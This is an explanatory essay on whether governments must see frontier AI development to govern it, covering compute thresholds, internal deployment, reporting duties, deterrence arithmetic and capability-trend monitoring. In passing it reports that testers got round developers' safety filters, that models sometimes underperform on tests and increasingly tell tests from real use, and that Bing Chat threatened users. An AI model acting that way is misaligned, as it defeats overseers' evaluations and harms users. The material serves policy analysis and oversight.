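# Whether governments must be able to see AI development in order to govern it, nationally and regionally

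## What governments can and cannot see of AI development

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and hold most of what is known about them. Many proposals for governing AI therefore start with visibility, meaning a public authority's ability to know, in time to act, what AI projects exist, what their systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for it. By 2026 developers were making the case too. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that "effective governance requires visibility". *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank AEI, asks for much the same. Others think governments already know enough but lack political commitment, the willingness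 to accept the drawbacks of acting on what they know. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) blames the failure of international AI governance on the industry's political economy rather than a lack of foresight. In 2026 Just Security, a law and policy journal, published a similar complaint about the US, that the administration was unwilling to regulate the most powerful developers and that bills in Congress kept stalling in committee. If visibility has to come first, governments should start with reporting duties and testing agencies, but if they mainly lack commitment, these measures may produce good information that nobody acts on.

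### From chips to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains such models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with input from over a hundred experts, divides development into stages. The information each party has changes considerably from one stage to the next.

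The hardware used to train AI is hard to hide, because training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres with power supplies to match. A few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing capacity sits in relatively few large data centres (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers each know something about this hardware, and outsiders can work out some of the rest. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*Our latest work*, November 2026 entry). Such an estimate doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whose model they are training.

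The developer then trains the model. It gathers and cleans a very large body of text, images and other data, runs it through the model for weeks or months, and then refines the result for particular uses. Its staff know what data was used and what went wrong. If the developer rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider knows that a customer has booked a very large job. A government may know none of this unless someone is required to report it.

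Developers know far more about their systems than the authorities overseeing them, a situation called information asymmetry. But during training, even developers do not know what the finished model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, a gap in scientific understanding. Requiring companies to report what they know can reduce the asymmetry, but it cannot give governments information that nobody has yet.

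Developers use capability evaluations to test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. The developer usually sees the results first and decides how much to publish. Government testers sometimes get access by agreement. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of their safety filters to two public bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The testers found ways round the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Evaluations have limits whoever runs them. Models can reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test by a shortcut, and they sometimes perform below their ability when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish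 tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

Employees of AI developers often use a model well before the public does. Use inside the company, before or without a public release, is called internal deployment. A public product generates user complaints, press coverage and independent research without the company's cooperation. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a model in internal use generates none of these signals, so regulators cannot reliably determine on their own which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The internal version may also be riskier, with fewer safeguards and with access to the company's code and servers.

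*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, estimates that unreleased models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. The lag can be longer. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. Safe Superintelligence, which an OpenAI co-founder started, has never released a model, and according to the institute the US government has no view into the company.

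After a model is released, its developer no longer holds most of the information about it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) explains that the company hosting a model can see how much its customers use it, while the maker of an application is better placed to see what people use it for. Sometimes one company fills all these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In other cases they are split: the French company Mistral had Microsoft host its Mistral Large model, and Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4. The harms may appear elsewhere, among people who have no dealings with any of these companies, such as job applicants or hospital patients.

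Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, and there may be no host that an authority can ask for information. Barnett notes that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

### Training compute and legal thresholds

A law that applies during training must depend on something that can be measured before anyone knows what the model can do. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), measures a total rather than a speed. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second together perform 4 ×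 10^18 per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10^26. Such thresholds are attractive because compute is known earlier than capabilities. Developers must reserve their chips in advance, so they can tell before training is complete that a model will cross the threshold, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but governments often learn of capabilities only after training or even deployment.

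Outsiders have a harder time determining how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, but it rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, a method that on average comes within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure.

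A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow from about two dozen at the end of 2024 to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the European threshold.

A deeper problem is that training compute is only a proxy for what an authority cares about. Recent models do better when they get more computation at the time of use, because they can work through a problem at length before answering. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a hypothetical case: a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used ten thousand times the usual computation per answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*,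 reviewed the European, American and British regimes and found that none imposes any duty based on computation at the time of use. Ansari still thinks thresholds are useful as a first screen for choosing which models to examine more closely.

### Objects and ways of seeing

"Seeing AI development" can mean knowing about inputs (how many chips there are, where the data centres are and how much power they draw), projects (who is training what), capabilities (what the resulting systems can do), or incidents and effects (such as a stolen model, a wave of fraud or a change in hiring). Knowing about one of these does not necessarily mean knowing about the others. A ministry with a perfect register of data centres could still be unaware of a training run inside one of them, and it could not tell from a complete list of training runs which models can write working malware.

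The ways of seeing AI development differ in how much they rely on the developer's word. Public disclosure is information that anyone can read, whether it comes from the developer or someone else. In confidential reporting, the developer gives the authority information that the public does not get. In hands-on testing, the authority or a body it trusts runs the system itself. Inspection means visiting to examine the premises, hardware or records. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. The AI industry has little like it. The nearest case in Charnock and colleagues is a three-week exercise in which a researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The exercise was a private arrangement with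 no government inspector.

In principle an authority could use any of these methods on any of the objects. The grid gives one pairing for each object.

| What the authority wants to see | Way of seeing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Inspection | Barnett proposes gathering large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, with checks against tampering; this is a proposal, not current practice |
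| Projects | Confidential reporting | A developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP |
| Capabilities | Hands-on testing | CAISI evaluates models before release in partnership with developers, among them OpenAI |
| Incidents and effects | Public disclosure | Stein and colleagues describe databases of AI incidents that civil society groups compile from public sources |

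### Transparency, verification and expertise

A government can have visibility into AI development without public transparency, so that the authority knows things the public does not. Charnock and colleagues recommend roughly this arrangement for models in internal use. The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive details, such as how much autonomy the models have or how much of the company's computing goes to them. They argue that full publication could help competitors and help attackers evade the safeguards.

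Verification means independently checking that what a developer or state declares is true. Confidential reports are not automatically verified. Kwon and Casper found that the new frontier AI laws in California and New York call for summaries of developers' risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to check the summaries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors do the checking, with deep access to non-public information. It notes that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products.

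Governments also need the expertise to understand what they see. An agency can have every document it asked for but no staff who can tell a good test from a bad one. It can also run out of time. OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require a CAISI evaluation before the most capable models are released, but would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on the plan, pointed out that the requirement would then be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, since CAISI would need the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

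### National and regional authorities

"National" here refers to the government of a single state, and "regional" to neighbouring states that act through a common body. The European Union is by far the strongest regional example, because its law binds its members directly and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Other groupings, such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, mostly offer a forum for shared guidance.

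A region may well have no frontier developer. Bengio and colleagues report that 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. This is partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Public laboratories have not filled the gap, since companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, according to IGCC's *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*. Wilkinson and colleagues write that developing countries largely depend on technology from the United States or China. Europe is in between, with two Mistral models on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the larger at roughly twice the threshold.

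An authority in a region without a frontier developer has no frontier training runs to inspect on its own territory, and the people who could answer its questions work under another government's laws. It may first encounter a model when the developer offers it for sale there, perhaps months after the developer's employees began using it. The region does control access to its market, which is why the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever that provider is based.

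## What it means to call visibility a precondition

A precondition is something that must be in place before another thing can happen. OpenAI's line that effective governance requires visibility sounds like a claim of that kind, but it could mean at least five things:

- A government cannot govern AI at all without visibility.
- Some functions of governance need visibility and others do not.
- Governance works better the more a government can see.
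- Visibility has to come first in time, before other rules.
- Visibility is enough, so a government that can see AI development can govern it.

These claims need different evidence. Evidence that better data would help a regulator work faster doesn't show that the regulator can do nothing without the data, or that it will act once it has them.

### What advocates of visibility claim

Most advocates of visibility make a weaker claim than the word "precondition" suggests. Whittlestone and Clark wrote that better information would make many AI policy problems more tractable, speed up regulation and let governments intervene earlier with measures lighter than regulation. They compared this information to inflation data, which seems apt, since a central bank with poor inflation data still sets interest rates but makes more mistakes. Under their proposal, governments would only test products already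 on sale and track published research, with no more access to a company's internal information than an ordinary customer has.

Kwon and Casper come closer to claiming strict necessity when they write that "effective governance requires basic visibility" into what developers are doing, what capabilities exist and what risks may be emerging. But "basic" visibility could be little more than a list of companies and models, and because the claim is limited to "effective" governance, governments might still govern without visibility, though badly.

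*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats visibility as one of three capacities a government can have. The others are allocation, which means influencing who gets AI capabilities, and enforcement, which means responding when someone breaks a rule. Visibility contributes to enforcement. If a law requires safety measures during training and a company ignores it, authorities can penalize the company only if they know about the violation. This claim concerns one function of governance, and it is hard to dispute.

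Other papers treat visibility as the first step. *AI Model Registries* (2024) describes a national register of AI models as a "foundational tool" that would make enforcement possible and support later regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that regulation should first aim to find and study the risks, but warns against waiting for that evidence before regulating. Politicians and investors who ask for more evidence before regulating AI may delay the transparency rules that would produce it. The tobacco industry used similar arguments in the 1960s.

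Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem for models in internal use, where oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. A reporting duty is itself a rule, and legislators have to adopt it while they still know little. If "visibility first" meant no rules until the government can see AI development, the government would never start. The workable version is that the earliest rules should include some that produce information. A legislature could still adopt other rules on the same day.

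Hardly anyone says outright that visibility is enough, and OpenAI itself calls strong institutions necessary but not sufficient. That view is more likely to be an unstated assumption in a policy that consists mainly of disclosure and doesn't specify what happens next. Under OpenAI's plan, for example, CAISI could recommend safeguards after its evaluation but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide whether to release. The plan does not rely on disclosure alone, because companies would also face consequences for failing to meet their safety obligations.

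*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) divides accountability into three conditions: someone can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. The US Food and Drug Administration does well by this standard with AI medical devices, because it reviews them before sale, puts questions to advisory committees and can order recalls. COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, does worse. Its maker keeps the method secret, and disclosing it would help, but the maker would still have no structured forum in which to answer for errors. Rost thinks disclosure achieves even less with frontier models, because an overseer with full access to a model's weights and training logs may still not know how it behaves when nobody is testing it. These ratings are one analyst's judgments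 of six cases, and Rost offers the pattern across them as a hypothesis.

Even when information reaches the public, the people affected may be unable to act on it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how North Carolina governs AI, finds that an inventory, a public roadmap and even a duty to give notice can exist without any right a person could invoke.

### What each function needs to see

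Governing AI involves at least five functions: choosing rules, applying them to particular companies and models, detecting breaches, punishing breaches, and revising the rules. Some of these functions depend more than others on whether governments can see AI inputs, projects, capabilities, incidents, and effects.

To choose rules, a government has to know roughly what current AI can do and what harm might result, but not the details of every developer's models. Much of this information is public. Whittlestone and Clark note that governments could have followed research on synthetic media and computer vision long before companies put these technologies into wide use. But the public record tends to show what a system did more than why. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the product but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report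 on the technical and organizational choices behind the behaviour. A government choosing rules at the time could have read about the threats in the newspapers but learned very little about their cause.

To decide which companies and models a rule should cover, a government has to see AI projects and usually their capabilities. Kwon and Casper give the example of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill in the US Congress. It would let regulators request code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which companies to ask. A rule can also cover the right companies but miss the most important models. The America First Policy Institute criticizes the Trump administration's June 2026 policies on government access to new AI for this, because they leave a loophole for undisclosed internal models.

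The rule determines what a government must see to detect breaches. For a cap on training compute, it must see inputs and projects. For a duty to test models for dangerous abilities, it must see something of the models' capabilities, if only to check the developer's results. If developers must report serious incidents, the government needs some other source of information about incidents, such as employees or customers. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has had no incidents or has hidden them.

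To punish a breach, an authority must prove what happened and who was responsible. This usually takes detailed evidence about one project, and perhaps one incident. A broad picture of the industry adds little, and the authority has more need for legal powers, lawyers and the willingness to take on a rich opponent.

Revising rules requires the most continuous information, mainly about capabilities and effects. Whittlestone and Clark distinguish measurement, which reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time. Compute thresholds show why the repetition matters. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today and the law covers models above 10^25, developers could get the same capability from a model below the threshold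 in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. An authority that tracked only compute would miss this, because every model above the threshold would still comply.

### Rules that need little sight of development

If governance were impossible without visibility, no rule could work unless the government was watching AI development. Several seem to.

Liability law can make a developer pay for harm its system causes even if no official monitored the training run. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training may not be directly applicable to a regime based mainly on liability, but associates such regimes with governments willing to settle for considerably less assurance of safety. After the harm occurs, the injured person has to find out that an AI system was involved and whose it was, and a court has to establish how it caused the harm. This requires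 knowledge of incidents and their effects, and enough access to the company's records to decide that case.

Liability is weakest where the harm is largest, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets. It also requires someone to sue. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that criminals or hostile states could steal a model and run it themselves, and that legal penalties would constrain them less. The paper concludes that rules on the use of AI will not prevent the most severe harms unless governments also regulate AI development.

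Export controls on chips apply to hardware, so a customs officer can stop a shipment of restricted chips without knowing what the buyer would have trained on them. Concentrated production makes the controls easier to enforce. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only ASML produces. Officials still need some information, but nearly all of it is about inputs. They need a rough idea of which chips matter for AI when they write the list of restricted chips, and they need to know where the chips go after the first sale. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, so that neither financial intelligence nor supply-chain data would reveal them.

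A flat ban on training above some amount of compute would be simple to write, since officials would not have to decide which models are dangerous. It would be hard to enforce, because the government would need a great deal of visibility into inputs and projects. In the version Barnett describes, the government would track new chips from the factory, and monitoring mechanisms on the hardware would distinguish training from ordinary use. If nobody trusted those mechanisms, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. The government would not need to evaluate models' capabilities until it had to decide whether to lower the limit.

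A government could prepare a ban before it knew whether it would need one. Barnett recommends this because a clear warning may arrive too late. Barnett also wants governments to track capabilities so that they know when to impose restraints. The two recommendations are compatible, but a government doesn't have to track capabilities before it can prepare a ban.

A government could also require every large data centre to meet the same security standard, with controls on who may enter and who can reach the servers. This would be meant to prevent the theft of model weights, which OpenAI's blueprint also recommends that developers guard against. Officials would have to list the data centres and send inspectors, but they would not need to know which ones held a frontier model. However, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, most large data centres contain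 general-purpose hardware rather than AI supercomputers, so most of the cost would fall on operators who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Securing only the data centres that hold frontier models would cost much less, but the government would have to know which ones they are.

So governments can govern some aspects of AI without monitoring capabilities. All four rules could operate without such monitoring, at least for a while. Each needs some information to show whether anyone is complying, as any law does. However, a government that cannot see AI development may have to wait until harm has happened, or impose a rule on many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones.

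### Detection, punishment and deterrence

A government may fail to notice a breach, or it may notice and do nothing. A simple model shows when each failure matters. It comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an economic analysis of law enforcement that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives, and uses a single probability that an offence ends in conviction. For AI it is useful to split that probability in two. Let p be the chance that the authority detects a breach and q the chance that punishment follows once it has. If F is the penalty and G is what the developer gains from the breach, a developer that cares only about expected money will comply when

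p × q × F > G

Suppose a developer would gain 200 million euros by skipping a required safety test, and the fine is 900 million. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if p × q is greater than 200/900, or about 0.22. If the authority punishes only one detected breach in ten (q = 0.1), the expected fine is at most 90 million euros, even if it detects every breach. The expected fine is also less than the gain, at 180 million, if the authority punishes every breach it detects but detects only one in five (p = 0.2).

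The binding constraint is the only factor whose improvement would change the outcome. It depends on where a government starts. In the table, the fine stays at 900 million and the gain at 200 million.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of punishment (q) | Expected fine, million euros | What would deter the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 81 | Raising q to 0.25; better detection alone would not |
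| 0.2 | 0.9 | 162 | Raising p to 0.25; surer punishment alone would not |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 144 | Raising either one to 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 18 | Raising both |

A government that detects 90% of breaches but punishes only a tenth of those has little to gain from more monitoring, while one that detects 20% and punishes nearly all of them has little to gain from stricter enforcement. The situation is easiest to misread when both rates are low. The government could double its detection rate, see no change in developers' behavior, and wrongly conclude that monitoring is useless. It would make the same mistake about enforcement if it increased only that.

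A legislature might prefer to raise the fine rather than hire more inspectors. As Becker explains, catching offenders uses public money, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.1, the fine would have to exceed 10 billion euros. But judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A regulator could similarly hesitate to impose a fine that would bankrupt its country's leading AI company, in which case raising F would lower q.

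The model treats p and q as separate, but in practice they are linked. Clear evidence makes an authority more likely to win a case and therefore more likely to bring it, so better visibility can raise q as well as p. Publicity may even create the political will to punish. The value of q also depends on more than political commitment, since a committed government can still lose in court or lack the staff to prosecute.

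Developers may also comply for reasons other than penalties. Becker's equation includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he notes that people who become more law-abiding commit fewer offences at the same level of punishment. A developer might run the safety test because its customers insist on it, because its engineers would resign otherwise, or because its managers think the rule is sensible. Such a developer would follow the rule even if the expected fine were well below the gain from breaking it.

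### What information is worth

Deterrence matters once a rule exists. Before that, a government has to decide whether to act, and information is useful to it only if it could change that decision. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard set out a way to calculate the value of information as the difference between how well a decision-maker can expect to do with it and without it.

Suppose that a suspected danger has a 0.1 probability of being real, and that acting against it costs 20 and averts a harm of 150 if it is real. Without further information, a government should not act, because acting costs 20 and averts an expected harm of only 0.1 × 150 = 15. Its expected loss is then 15. With perfect information, it would act only when the danger was real, and its expected loss would be 0.1 × 20 = 2. The information is therefore worth 15 − 2 = 13.

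A government that would not act even if it knew the danger was real has an expected loss of 15 with or without the information, so the information is worth nothing to it. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a similar obstacle to international agreements on AI and attributes it to American and Chinese incentives.

If the probability of the danger is 0.5, the government should act without waiting to find out, since it would pay 20 to avert an expected harm of 75. Perfect information would still be worth 10, because it would save the cost of acting in the half of cases where there was no danger. But if the harm could happen while the government was gathering evidence, delay could easily do more harm than the evidence was worth. Information is most valuable when acting and not acting have the same expected cost. With these numbers, that happens at a probability of about 0.13, where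 perfect information is worth about 17.

Many governments probably fall between those willing to act on suspicion and those that would not act even with proof. Suppose officials treat acting as though it cost 100, because they fear a fight with the industry, while the cost to society is still 20. At a probability of 0.5, they will not act on suspicion, because the expected harm of 75 is below 100, and society's expected loss is 75. With proof they would act, because the full harm of 150 is above 100, and society's expected loss would drop to 10. The information is then worth 65 to society, compared with 10 when officials counted only the true cost. But if officials treated acting as though it cost 200, they would not act even with proof, and the information would be worth nothing. Weak commitment can therefore make visibility more valuable or worthless, depending on how weak it is.

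The calculation assumes perfect information, which no evaluation of an AI model provides. It also treats the danger as fixed, like tomorrow's weather, whereas developers can react to being watched. If a government tests only released models, for instance, a company may keep its best model in internal use for longer. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases where other parties may change their behaviour in response. A lone decision-maker can never be worse off for having free information, because it can ignore what it learns, but a government can be worse off if its monitoring changes what developers do.

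### A claim that evidence could settle

The slogan that visibility is a precondition for governing AI is most worth testing as two narrower claims. The first is that a government must be able to see AI projects and capabilities in time to act if it is to target, enforce and revise rules that depend on what particular models can do. The second is that lack of visibility is now the binding constraint, so better information would change what governments do even if their political commitment stayed the same.

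A government could need visibility for all of those functions and still lack something else they require. It would then be right to build up its ability to see AI development, but it could not expect much from that alone. The most direct evidence is what governments have done when they already had the information they needed.

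## The argument that governing AI requires monitoring it

Advocates of monitoring rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from several papers, it has four premises:

1. A government can intervene well only if it knows when a dangerous capability is near.
2. Developers have this knowledge, and they have reasons not to share it.
3. The most capable systems run inside companies before the public gets them.
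4. Intervening after release may be too late.

The conclusion is that governments must monitor AI development as well as the resulting products. The argument is about severe dangers that could arrive quickly. It is much weaker for something like a biased hiring program, which an authority can test while it is on sale and order the maker to fix.

### From testing products to monitoring development

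Early proponents of monitoring asked for much less than later ones. In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark complained that AI developments such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept catching governments off guard. They wanted governments to measure how systems already in use behave, including whether they are biased or fail in unfamiliar conditions, and to follow research by counting papers, tracking scores on standard tests and estimating the computing power used for each result.

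Whittlestone and Clark's best example was facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from several companies and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and also found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, partly because companies would fix flaws to avoid bad publicity.

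A footnote in the paper disclaims privileged access to company secrets, but elsewhere the paper allows for confidential exchanges with industry about security threats.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not take up the proposal, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy harmful technology that governments had no tools to deal with. They also predicted that the information gap would widen until a deployment surprised policymakers and led to hurried, imprecise laws. They expected private interests to fund their own measurement schemes, designed around commercial concerns.

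These predictions are too vague to score, but parts of them look right. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, still worried that disruption from AI would lead to poorly reasoned measures, and gave a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Much of the measurement of frontier models does happen outside government, though the results don't always suit the companies. In May 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) publicly concluded that a risk report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not adequately support its own conclusion.

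In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, shifted the argument from products to development. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that it is hard to stop people misusing a model once it is deployed, and that capabilities spread. They therefore wanted developers to register and report to regulators during development, which would tell regulators much more than an ordinary customer could learn. They also called for safety standards and ways to enforce them, possibly including licences.

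Three proposals from 2026 would give governments a closer view inside AI companies. Barnett recommends that governments at least protect employees who speak out and require developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware. OpenAI and IFP focus on one capability, the automation of AI research. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds it up further (recursive self-improvement), a government might have little time to respond.

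### Knowing when a dangerous capability is near

Barnett's version of the first premise is demanding. Governments would need a warning before anyone trained a model that could directly cause a catastrophe, or one that could automate AI research, which might soon produce something more dangerous.

The best evidence for the premise is that AI capabilities can change suddenly. IFP cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose release marked a significant jump in AI's cybersecurity capabilities. In IFP's most worrying scenarios, jumps of that size happen weekly or daily. A government that learned of each one months later would be preparing its defences against models that had already been surpassed.

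Critics reply that the tools for detecting an approaching capability are poor. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objected that the tasks are unlike real work, because a computer has to be able to score them and none involves dealing with anyone else. Witkin also thought METR's sample of human workers was too small and unrepresentative. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks (METR 2026). The estimates are therefore imprecise. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

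The tests may also overstate what the models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents finished real research tasks inside the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate was 46% in October, but METR's tests gave public models time horizons of up to 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such company data to argue that the charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

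The trend seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty about human times. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It would therefore be a bad idea to write a law that applied to every model with a horizon above, for example, 40 hours, but a government could still learn from the trend that it has months rather than years to prepare.

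Naam's objection also partly supports monitoring, because if public tests are misleading, a government has more reason to ask companies for their internal data. The figures that corrected the public tests came from inside the companies, and outsiders had them only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish them.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

Even an accurate report describes the past. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

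2^(t/d)

Suppose a developer reports once a year. Just before the next report, the horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, since the last report. If that report gave a horizon of 27 hours, a little over three working days, the horizon would now be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. With quarterly reports, it would have grown by a factor of only 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, to about 48 hours.

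The table compares this with two slower estimates. IFP cites a doubling time of about seven months, and METR's January update gave about 4.3 months for models since 2023.

| Doubling time | Growth before the next yearly report | Before the next quarterly report | Before the next monthly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

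Moving from yearly to quarterly reports brings most of the gain. But if an agency takes two months to analyse each quarterly report, its information can be five months old, and the factor rises from 1.8 to 2.6.

In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest that the US president use the Defense Production Act, a law that allows surveys of the country's industrial base, to ask frontier developers every quarter what their best models can do, including those used only internally. OpenAI's blueprint includes a yearly independent audit. That might be often enough to check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it would be a poor way to learn how fast capabilities are changing.

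The calculation assumes that growth continues at the same rate and that the time horizon tracks something a government cares about. A 10% error in the doubling time makes little difference, since the yearly growth factor would still be between 8 and 13. Imprecise measurement is a bigger problem, because the range from 5 to 66 hours represents more than a year of progress at this rate. Officials could therefore learn less than they would like from a quarterly report on a single model, even if the report is up to date. They would learn more by comparing many models over time.

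If Naam is right, progress on real work is slower. Even so, between March and October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. A yearly report from March would have been badly out of date by October.

### What developers know and keep back

IFP lists what it would like developers to disclose, in five categories. Three concern the technology and its pace:

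- general capabilities and the science behind them, such as how much each training method contributes to progress;
- abilities that matter for AI research, such as coding, designing experiments and managing a project;
- how far a company has automated its own research, including how often people review the work and how much better its internal models are than its public ones.

The other two categories are a company's risk management, including its incidents, and the documents that describe how it wants its models to behave. US law requires companies to publicly disclose almost nothing in the first three categories, and state laws cover risk management only in part.

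AI companies used to publish more. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power and data affect capabilities. This may explain why Whittlestone and Clark wrote in a 2021 footnote that governments could do without inside information. A government that did without it today would miss a good deal.

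The clearest evidence that developers hold knowledge back comes from Anthropic, which invited METR to examine its internal data from August to October 2026 and find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had access to information on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

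Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. That reason is respectable and might even serve safety, but the public still has to trust METR for the finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy, and contrasts this with the independence standards for bank examiners.

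An opponent of compulsory reporting could answer that companies share a lot voluntarily. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict text. He accepted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

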